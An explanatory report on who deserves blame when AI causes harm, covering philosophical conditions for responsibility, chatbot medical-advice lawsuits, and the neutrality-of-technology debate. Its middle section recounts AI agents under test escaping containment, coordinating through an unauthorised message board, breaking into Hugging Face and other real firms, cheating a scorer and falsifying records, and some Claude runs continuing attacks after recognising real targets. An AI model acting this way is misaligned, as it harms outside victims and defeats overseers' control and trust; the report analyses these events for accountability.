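# Blaming the AI model or the company behind it: moral responsibility for harm done by AI

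## What blame requires, and who could be blamed when AI does harm

Moral responsibility for harm done by artificial intelligence (AI) is a topic in ethics and law about who, if anyone, deserves blame when a computer system that no person directs step by step injures someone, costs them money or denies them something they had a right to. Philosophers of computing were writing about it in the 1980s, and lawsuits have since brought it before the courts. People who agree on all the facts of an accident can still disagree about whether to blame the machine, the company that built it, the company that deployed it, particular employees, the user, the commercial pressures behind it or the government that allowed it.

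In this report, the model is the trained network that produces outputs, such as the text of an answer. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and safeguards through which it acts. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system on or for other people. Sometimes one firm is both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the chatbot. A supermarket that rents someone else's model for its website is only a deployer.

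### Causing, deserving blame, having to pay, having to prevent

Some of the disagreement arises because people use the word "responsible" for several different things. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) separates two of them, causing a harm and being to blame for it, with the example of a visitor who knocks over a valuable Ming vase in a friend's hall. If a child ran into him so hard that he stumbled, or if someone had just put the vase behind the door he opened, he helped to cause the breakage but is not to blame for it. Being blameworthy means deserving moral criticism for a wrong, which requires more than helping to cause the harm.

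Though blameless, the visitor still owes his friend an account of what happened, and he could be criticized for not giving one. Duff calls this being answerable. In the same way, a company can owe the public an explanation well before anyone knows whether it did wrong.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without blame. Duff gives the example of an English offence of causing polluting matter to enter certain waters, for which a court can convict a person who had no reasonable way of knowing that they were doing it. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust because a conviction condemns as well as punishes. The practical argument for them is that proving what a defendant knew is slow and expensive, so if prosecutors had to prove it, some who did know would escape and the law would deter less. Ordering someone to pay compensation without fault is easier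 to defend, because the order need not condemn anybody. Conversely, a visitor who breaks the vase through plain carelessness deserves some blame but has not committed criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness.

Responsibility can also mean a duty to prevent future harm, which a person can have without having done anything wrong. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) contrasts a developer who gave too little thought to the risk of racial discrimination, and so must answer for past damage, with a start-up that is responsible for complying with data-protection law from now on. Buddeberg draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that people whose ordinary conduct helps sustain an unjust arrangement share responsibility for it, even where nobody could trace a particular injury to any one of them.

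### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame require that the person had enough control over what they did and knew enough about what they were doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds these two conditions at the core of the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and traces them back at least to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions because it divides control into a causal connection with the outcome and the freedom to choose one's action.

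Both conditions are looser than they sound. For example, a driver whose steering fails has no control when he swerves into a parked car, but Duff notes that the parked car's owner may fairly blame him if he never had his own car checked. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on AI, makes the same point with a driver who knows that she has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She had no control when she crashed, but she did when she got into the car, and she knew the risk. If this is right, being unable to steer a machine after starting it is not by itself an excuse. Whether this reasoning covers every AI system is disputed because of possible "responsibility gaps", which are harms for which blame seems fitting although no person or organisation meets the conditions for it.

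Culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance that a person is to blame for, complicates the knowledge condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who works at a gym and presses a button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John had not bothered to read the sign above the button, which said "Caution: activates treadmill". Most philosophers hold that his ignorance does not excuse him, at least not completely, because he is to blame for it. By contrast, *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, by Alvarez and Littlejohn, describes a host who spoons sugar into a guest's tea without knowing that someone has mixed arsenic into the sugar. The host has a good excuse, because hosts have no reason to test their sugar.

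Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen to be blamed. Some say he must have believed that this kind of injury might follow, others that believing somebody might get hurt is enough. The choice matters a lot for AI, because a developer can hardly predict a particular sentence shown to a particular customer but can easily predict that some customers will ask about their medicines.

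Philosophers also dispute the harder question of when ignorance is culpable at all. On the strict view of philosophers such as Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, John is to blame for pressing the button only if he is to blame for his ignorance, and he is to blame for his ignorance only if he skipped the sign knowing that he ought to read it. If he skipped it without a thought, he is to blame only if he knowingly neglected to inform himself at some earlier moment, and there may be no such moment. Applied consistently, this argument excuses a great many people whom everyone ordinarily blames, and most philosophers take that as evidence that the argument is mistaken. William FitzPatrick argues that ignorance is culpable when the person could reasonably have been expected to find out and failed to through faults like arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. Neil Levy objects that a man who does not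 see his arrogance as a fault has, from his own point of view, no reason to correct it. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland 2020) describes another rival to the strict view, on which ignorance is culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern.

On the strict view, but not on the others, a company is blameless if it sincerely never thought of testing its product. The dispute loses most of its practical importance once someone has warned the company in writing, because the company may then have knowingly decided not to test, which would make it blameworthy even on the strict view.

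### A pharmacy's chatbot

An invented case will help to keep the candidates for blame apart. A chain of pharmacies puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. A woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows the clotting of blood, asks whether she may take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The reply on her screen is that she may, at the normal dose. In fact the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and five days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. The candidates, from the machine outwards:

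- The model generated the sentence. The same question, put slightly differently, usually gets a correct warning.
- The surrounding system passed the sentence on to her. It had no filter for questions about combining drugs and no way of handing a customer over to a pharmacist.
- The developer had test results in which the model missed about one dangerous drug combination in fifty. It put a caution deep in the documentation and sold the model to pharmacies anyway.
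- The deployer, the pharmacy chain, wrote the chatbot's instructions ("be brief and reassuring") and launched it without trying the questions that customers ask every day.
- Among the staff, an engineer at the developer reported the one-in-fifty figure, and her manager postponed the repair. A pharmacist at the chain forwarded two earlier bad answers to head office and got no reply.
- The user asked a sensible question, clicked past a notice that answers might contain errors, and did not ring her doctor.
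- The business model made it profitable for the chain to have fewer pharmacists answering questions, and for the developer to sell before a competitor did.
- The government licensed pharmacists but set no rules for software doing part of their job, and its own clinics had bought the same chatbot.

All eight played some part in causing the harm, but they differed in control and knowledge. The developer knew the error rate and could have refused the sale. The chain is in John's position, since the information was there and nobody read it. The pharmacist who forwarded the bad answers looks blameless, and her warning makes whoever ignored it more blameworthy. The customer knew the least of anyone. A business model and a piece of filtering software can't know anything, so blaming them seems to be a way of blaming the people who chose them or keep them in place. Whether the model itself could be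 blamed is contested, as is whether a company can be a "group agent", an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them in a way not reducible to any one member.

Small changes to the facts can change how blame is divided. If the developer's contract had forbidden medical use, the chain would deserve more of the blame. If the woman's doctor had told her that morning never to take ibuprofen, she might deserve some, though the chain would still have launched an untested chatbot.

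Philosophers call the difficulty of dividing blame among many contributors the problem of many hands. The problem predates modern AI. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to place the blame on any one person. That difficulty is no reason to think everyone involved was innocent.

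Real chatbot cases involve much the same parties. In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket Pak'nSave launched a bot that suggested meals from ingredients customers typed in. The NZ Herald reported that a political commentator, Liam Hehir, entered water, bleach and ammonia and received a recipe for an "aromatic water mix". Mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic gas. The supermarket's parent company told Gizmodo that some people had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose", and a notice to users already warned that no human reviewed the recipes. The company also promised to "keep fine-tuning" the bot. It therefore blamed users but also accepted a duty to prevent more bad recipes. Hehir was plainly testing the bot's limits, so the complaint about misuse is fairer against him than it would be against a customer looking for a meal idea.

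A much graver case reached court in October 2026. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer with severe epilepsy, had died in February after tapering off her anti-seizure drug. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), ChatGPT helped her cut the dose from 400 milligrams towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), adds that when she asked whether to go back on the drug, the chatbot told her to stay at zero the next day. The official cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents attribute it to the advice, but no court has yet ruled on that, so even causation is unsettled. OpenAI responded that it had withdrawn the older model involved and that newer ones were better, which doesn't address who is to blame for Wan's death.

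The parents are suing OpenAI over conduct they attribute to ChatGPT. Their complaint, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* summarises it, is that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. A Florida man, Scott Winters, had brought a similar suit in July over advice that he says put him off seeking treatment before a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he also alleges OpenAI put user engagement and profit ahead of public safety, which extends the complaint to the company's business model. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

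### Judging a thing without blaming it

An engineer who finds cracks in a bridge can call it a bad bridge and close it without thinking the bridge is guilty. Who skipped the inspections is a separate question, and the answer doesn't affect whether the bridge stays closed. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) says a technical artefact can be a "moral factor", something that affects whether things go well or badly, without being a moral agent, a being that others can hold to moral demands and blame for failing them.

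The pharmacy's chatbot is a bad product in this way. One can call the model unsafe, rank it below a competitor's and demand its withdrawal without settling whether a model can deserve blame. Being a bad product is harder to separate from deserving blame with a chatbot than with a bridge, because a chatbot replies in the first person and sounds as if it cares. Anthropomorphism, which means treating a machine as though it had human motives, feelings or a will, makes it easy to go from "this model is dangerous" to "this model is to blame".

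### Why it matters where the blame lands

For victims, blame is partly a form of recognition, because holding someone responsible for an injury affirms that it was a wrong done to a person who counts. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts this but disputes that blame is indispensable, since a funeral also honours the dead without accusing anyone. It argues that prevention, too, may need only a programmer who corrects the fault. That works when somebody is already willing to correct it, but in the pharmacy case two employees had reported the problem and their superiors did not act on it. Those superiors lacked a reason to act, and the prospect of blame can provide one.

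Deterrence therefore depends on who is blamed. Managers who expect to answer for bad advice will pay for testing. If customers are blamed for trusting the chatbot, the chain has little reason to do more than enlarge the notice, and if only the developer is blamed, the chain may be just as careless with the next supplier. Who is blamed also affects what gets repaired. Blaming the model leads to retraining it, but customers would still have no way to reach a pharmacist through the website. Sacking the manager who postponed the repair leaves in place the sales targets that made postponing it attractive.

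Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, worry that blaming an AI system shields the people behind it. Their main example is a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that the American insurer UnitedHealth allegedly used to refuse care that doctors had approved. The plaintiffs say that the company knew of a 90 per cent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park also argue that opaque software does not make responsibility unclear. Investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every step either, but they still hold people responsible for their decisions about design and use.

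However, Killoran and Park propose reading the public's anger at the machine as evidence rather than dismissing it. "I don't know how it works" suggests a failure of transparency; "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that people have lost authority they should have kept; and outrage that such a thing could happen suggests that someone has broken a shared moral standard. Each complaint then leads back to designers, deployers or regulators. This is still a proposal, and Killoran and Park leave the link between such complaints and legal outcomes to future research. It also matters who is complaining. A customer who says the algorithm got it wrong is reporting the only part of the system she can see, while the chain's managers chose the algorithm and could have tested it.

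## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: a rogue model or a careless company

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Headlines said that the models had "gone rogue", and critics replied that the phrase took the blame off OpenAI. OpenAI has since published a good deal about what its staff saw and when, so readers can check both views against the facts.

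### What happened, and when OpenAI noticed

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left off the filters that stop its public products from helping hackers, to measure the most the models could do. The models ran as agents, so each copy could run commands and work for a long time without a person approving each step. OpenAI intended the test environment to keep them off the internet, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

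METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI, examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. They obtained passwords and similar credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

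OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI issued with it on 26 August give this sequence:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another on an internal server and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | An alert led staff to the test, and they let it continue |
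| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security staff closed the gaps they found and restarted the tests; the leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Staff did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not notice |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert started an investigation, which led to Hugging Face on 20 July; OpenAI went public the next day |

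The escape of 8 July went on for eleven days before OpenAI noticed it, through an alert about its own systems. Hugging Face had already caught the intruder without help. On 16 July it announced that an AI system had run the attack "end to end", though it did not know whose, and said that it had told law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had touched any of OpenAI's data.

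### Anthropic's three break-ins

The news prompted OpenAI's competitor Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, the earliest in April, a Claude model had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had missed this for about three months, as had the two organisations it managed to reach. Meta disclosed a similar incident within weeks.

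Claude did not break out of its test environment, which had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests. Anthropic's instructions said that there was no access. A human security tester misinformed in this way would have much the same excuse as the host who unknowingly serves arsenic in the tea, but that excuse would no longer hold once the tester realised that the target was real. The three Claude models differed in whether they recognised this and how they responded. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then returned to the belief that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

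Anthropic classed all this as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software through which a model acts, and alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic also said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineering custom of investigating accidents without accusing anyone. It thereby accepted a duty to prevent a repetition but left open who deserves blame for what had already happened. Blaming the model isn't always convenient for a developer. Anthropic sells the model, and customers may forgive a badly configured test more easily than a product that keeps attacking after it has recognised a real victim.

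### The case against the company

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that describing the attack as an AI acting on its own draws some criticism away from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. OpenAI's later measurements support his emphasis on the safeguards. When the company restored the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold.

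Even so, switching off the filters is easier to defend than leaving the agents unmonitored. A test of hacking ability is of little use if the model refuses to hack, whereas monitoring does not stop a model from showing what it can do. If anything in the set-up was careless, it was the failure to monitor such powerful agents. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, and it now requires such monitoring for tests of this kind.

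Cools also said in July that the system "followed specific instructions", but evidence made public later counts against this. The agents' logged reasoning shows that some of them understood the limits of their task. One noted that its instructions were to exploit the test's target, "not external HF" (Hugging Face), but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Other agents read the same board, called the attack unethical and declined to join.

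The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the company more bluntly: "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness." He argues that a language model only produces text, which a harness turns into action. Everyone who builds such systems knows that their plans are often strange, so a careful company restricts what the harness may carry out. Newport relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods in its race against Anthropic, that it had been told these could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", and that staff were "unsurprised" when one happened. If this account is accurate, OpenAI is blameworthy even on the strictest view of culpable ignorance, because it heard a specific warning and carried on. The case against OpenAI doesn't depend on the newspaper's account, though, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)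 drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's own report, which shows that people inside the company had seen agents break out weeks earlier.

### What OpenAI said about its own responsibility

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, read OpenAI's first statement as an excuse. He paraphrased it for Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told the same outlet that the statement was primarily publicity and secondarily an admission.

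Klingebiel's paraphrase is unfair to the wording of the 21 July statement, which does not use the word "rogue" and says that OpenAI "intentionally" left safeguards off. But he has a point about the emphasis. In the account of the attack, the models do nearly everything. They are "hyperfocused", go "to extreme lengths" and find the way out, while OpenAI's staff discover the problem, investigate and repair. The statement contains no apology and no mention of the warnings in May and June. A week later the company added that it takes seriously its "responsibility to identify and prepare for risks", which is about future conduct.

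OpenAI went further in its documents of 26 August. It wrote that "this incident should never have occurred", that it had not extended its safeguards to all internal tests, and that weaknesses in handling early signs had contributed. It also found that its training had rewarded some agents for cheating by similar means. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying post that they "should have". With "should", it comes close to accepting blame, because it concedes that staff ought to have reacted sooner and not only that they had the means to. In the same post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world", which is an odd description of harm that its own test had done to another company.

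### Why the model's part still matters

Still, the claim that the agents directed themselves has support outside OpenAI. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Inquirer that the system "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell", with more autonomy than anyone had seen from a language model in an attack. He was especially struck that the agents seemed to have picked the target themselves. He compared OpenAI's test to putting a student in a room, telling him to show how bad he can be, locking the door and leaving for the weekend. The student escapes, works out who has the test answers and burgles the teacher's house.

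The technology journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks the two camps are wrong to treat their claims as incompatible. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he argues that AI companies are responsible for how their models behave and also do not fully control them, and that the break-in demonstrated both. He doubts that any publicity could outweigh the risk of a model that attacks other companies, in reply to readers who had called the attack a marketing stunt. He also answers readers who had told him that software has no intentions and so is no cause for alarm, saying that people whose servers are under attack will hardly care whether the attacker is sentient.

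In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander first concedes most of the critics' facts: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had removed the usual guardrails, and it may have botched the test environment. He also grants that in some sense the AI only did what it was told, but says that this is "how misalignment was always going to work". He draws on the old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible destroys the world in doing so, without disobeying anyone. On his account, the danger comes from training a system to succeed at tasks until it pursues success by means its makers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

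Newport, a critic of AI alarm, and Alexander, a leading voice of it, disagree about how frightened to be, but both say that nothing about the incident was fundamentally surprising. That is bad for OpenAI, because a company can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen what both of them call predictable.

Part of the disagreement is over what "rogue" means. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, denied in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the system had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word in a narrower sense, to mean that the model's behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that it had developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was plainly a forbidden way to finish the task. Alexander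 reports that the writer Samuel Hammond uses the word more strictly, only for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

The evidence fits Hobbhahn's usage best. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to falsify records of their cheating, mostly to fool the automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to get around, so the later attacks gained them nothing.

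Whether the model's tendencies count as part of the problem also affects what gets fixed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. If a company only strengthened the test environment, its models would still have these tendencies when it sold or deployed them. But OpenAI's training produced the tendencies, if inadvertently, so tracing the break-in to them also traces it to the company.

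### "Civilizations"

The argument over language peaked at the end of August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the two investigations in what he called plain English. *The rise and fall of agent civilizations* (Patel, 2026) described three successive "civilizations" of agents inside OpenAI's systems. Patel called one coordinating agent Philip, after the king of Macedon, and another Alexander. He wrote that agents were giddy with excitement, that they died, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group.

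The economist Christian Catalini replied that such language "points attention at the wrong problem and the wrong solution". He said that the models did not want to escape and that companies in a race have every incentive to neglect security. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the essay "dangerously misleading". *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints his argument that human-like descriptions distract from the lax test environment, could lead people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. Seth says agents follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope".

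The columnist Parmy Olson writes in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that "the danger is real, but the failures were human." She adds that one could describe a viral infection in Patel's style, since it too involves complex coordination, but nobody would conclude that viruses have motives.

Patel replied that he would not hesitate to call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization, according to Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. He saw no value in refusing to use words like "intention" and "motivation" for behaviour that made no sense without them. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) defends such language on more practical grounds. He argues that someone who thinks of the agents as broadly human-like would expect them to cooperate, form a hierarchy and sometimes refuse, while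 someone who thinks of them as mere programs needs a new theory to explain each behaviour. He points out that people say Amazon "wants" something or "is afraid of" something without supposing that a company has feelings.

Patel's words for feelings and death add nothing to the explanation, and Seth and Olson are right that the agents' logs are poor evidence for them. Patel's words for goals are harder to do without. Olson prefers OpenAI's drier explanation, that the agents cheated for reward and were extremely persistent, but being persistent means continuing to pursue a goal. Seth's comparison with water is also a poor guide for anyone who has to guard such a system. In early July OpenAI's security staff dealt with what looked like a compromised server. They removed the stolen credentials, closed the known gaps and restarted the tests, and a day later agents were back on the internet by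 another route. A team that had thought of the agents as still trying to get out might have expected that. OpenAI hasn't published its staff's reasoning, so this is a guess, but it suggests that refusing to talk about goals can itself lead to carelessness.

### Whether a goal can be an excuse

The critics' most serious charge is that talk of rogue agents shifts blame away from the company. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who study the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions may end up making the company's defence for it. The METR and Redwood investigation shows how that could happen. Its agreement with OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Greenblatt states this limit openly, but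 someone who read only that report would learn far more about the agents' schemes than about who left them running.

The headlines did not, however, stop officials from pursuing OpenAI. Nguyen and colleagues themselves list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and complain that much of the public language around these inquiries adopts the "rogue agent" framing. That framing could still affect which documents investigators ask for.

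People can also attribute intentions to models while blaming the industry. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the way Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, describes the models as following a strategy to understand how they would be graded. But Salvaggio acknowledges that Coxon also warns that competition is leading AI companies to abandon safety protocols. Coxon's description was also plausible, since Greenblatt found that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

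Explaining something's behaviour by its goals does not generally excuse the people in charge of it. If a dog gets through a broken fence because it wants the neighbour's chickens, an owner who knew about the fence is no less to blame. The same is true when the one with the goal is a person. In Shea-Blymyer's story, the student is guilty of burgling the teacher's house, but whoever told him to be as bad as he could and then left for the weekend is also to blame. Calling the model "rogue" does not show that its conduct displaced OpenAI's responsibility instead of adding to it, or that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, and both would have to be true for the model's goals to excuse the company.

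The agents' independence may even count against OpenAI. Lack of control excuses a driver whose steering fails without warning, but not one who knew she might have a seizure and drove anyway. OpenAI could not direct the agents while it did not know what they were doing, but it had decided to start the tests, run them without its monitors and restart them after the failure in early July. "You're building the AI," Hobbhahn said. "You have to be able to contain it." So anyone who believes the agents were highly self-directed should expect more precautions from OpenAI and judge it more harshly for not taking them.

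OpenAI can argue in its defence that it had little reason to expect the break-in. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that the industry had done it for years, though with less powerful models. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI's technical report describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta make such events look less rare, but they came too late to show what OpenAI should have known in June.

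The defence is good for the particular flaw and for the first escape in May, but much weaker for July. By then staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, had traced an alert to the message board, and had rebuilt a server that agents had taken over. They could see that the agents might find another flaw without having to predict which one. In OpenAI's favour, this knowledge was scattered. One team had seen the agents' notes in May, the staff on call in June had judged that the test could go on, and the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled those signs.

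## The claim that AI is a neutral tool and only its users can be blamed

Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, but in many other cases a user does ask for something harmful, such as a fake nude of a classmate, and the AI system produces it. The developer can then say that it only provided a tool and that the user is to blame. This argument draws on the neutrality thesis, the view that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its use can be judged.

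### From a slogan about guns to an argument

Most people know the thesis from the American gun lobby's slogan, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". The philosopher Joseph Pitt adapted the slogan for the title of a 2014 essay, which his critics treat as the most thorough defence of the thesis. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs the essay's main argument, which is roughly steps 1 to 3 below. Steps 4 to 6 add what people usually use the slogan to argue.

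1. A technology is good or bad in itself, in more than a trivial sense, only if people can identify values in the object.
2. People who examine the object find only physical features.
3. So the technology is not good or bad in itself, except perhaps in a trivial sense.
4. People deserve blame for their choices, and a thing that makes no choices deserves none.
5. The harm happened because the user chose to use the thing harmfully.
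6. So the user, and nobody else, is to blame.

In support of step 2, Pitt imagines someone studying the blueprint of a road bridge that critics call racist because it is too low for buses. A critic can point to the number that gives the height, but the blueprint is full of numbers, and Pitt sees no principled way to pick out one of them as a value. He asks whether values have colours, or how much they weigh. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, reject his conclusion but set out a second argument of his, that if objects had values, any object would have too many. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, the players may see it as a step towards a professional career, and someone else may think it doesn't belong at a university. Pitt thinks it would be arbitrary to call any one of these the stadium's own value. He grants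 that people's values shape every decision they make in building something, but he calls this trivial because it is true of all human decisions.

Pitt also suspects his opponents of looking for an excuse. "You choose to use this machine to commit that act," he writes, so you can't blame the machine. Miller replies that the neutrality thesis provides excuses too, since arms companies use it to say they merely supply neutral tools.

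Even if Pitt is right about everything up to step 5, step 6 doesn't follow. His argument would then show that the user is to blame and the gun isn't, but not that nobody else is to blame. Gun designers and sellers also make choices, and Pitt himself insists that people make value-laden decisions at every stage of making an object.

### Bridges, benches and pillows

The best-known attack on the claim that technology is neutral is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), by the political theorist Langdon Winner. One way a technology can be political, Winner argues, is that the design of a particular object settles who gets what. Winner's example is the overpasses that the planner Robert Moses built above Long Island's parkways, supposedly low enough to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who would have taken a bus to the beach. Historians dispute the story. A less disputed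 example is city benches with bars between the seats that stop homeless people from lying down.

In Winner's other sense, a type of technology requires or strongly favours a certain way of organising power, however it is designed. A state that keeps atomic bombs needs a strict chain of command to control them. Moses could have built higher bridges, but no redesign would make it safe to keep atomic bombs without that chain of command.

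Miller proposes a test for when a value is in an object. The object's function must be value-laden and require certain physical features, and those features must have no other reasonable justification. The bars on a bench pass if their only purpose is to keep people from sleeping there. Miller admits that establishing this takes some inference, as discovering the electron did. He also objects to Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement of some state of affairs that motivates people to act. It is hard to see how a bridge could endorse anything, so the definition comes close to ruling out values in objects from the start.

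Another objection doesn't depend on artefacts having hidden values. *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* argues that an artefact makes certain actions more likely in given circumstances. Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* puts it more briefly: guns are "much more biased toward killing people than, say, pillows", although people have smothered relatives with pillows. I find nothing in Pitt's argument that answers this objection, because it is about how often things happen. If every gun in a town were replaced with a pillow, fewer people would die, even though nobody's character had changed.

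### What a defender of neutrality can accept

A defender of the thesis can agree with most of this. She can say that guns make killing easier and that the state should restrict them for that reason. She can condemn Moses, if the story is true, as long as she attributes the racism to him and not to the bridges. She can also say that engineers should refuse to build things they expect people to use for evil.

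Miller thinks this last concession is too weak. His example is the Nazi death camps, whose furnaces and gas chambers had features that served only mass killing and its concealment. If such things are neutral, the case against building them depends on weighing the likely bad uses against possible good ones, and Miller thinks nobody should have to do that. He seems right about objects with a single, evil purpose. But most AI models have thousands of purposes, so both sides would end up weighing their likely uses.

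The thesis does more damage when people also use it to excuse a technology's makers. The philosopher John Danaher writes that it "gives great succour to inventors and engineers" because it seems to absolve them. Miller gives the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters. Speer later admitted that he had exploited technicians' belief that their work was neutral. A consistent follower of Pitt should reject Speer's excuse, because Speer's actions were human choices.

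### A model has tendencies before anyone uses it

A person using a knife makes nearly every decision about what it does, whereas someone who types six words into an image generator leaves the model to fill in the pose, lighting and expression. The developer can also train the model to refuse requests more or less often, which is a kind of control that a knife maker never had. This control makes it hard to say what a neutral model would be, because even releasing a model that complies with every request, and so may seem most like a knife, is a decision someone made.

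Danaher adds that technology would stop being neutral if it had preferences of its own and acted on them. People dispute whether any model is an agent in that sense, but the point about tendencies doesn't depend on the answer.

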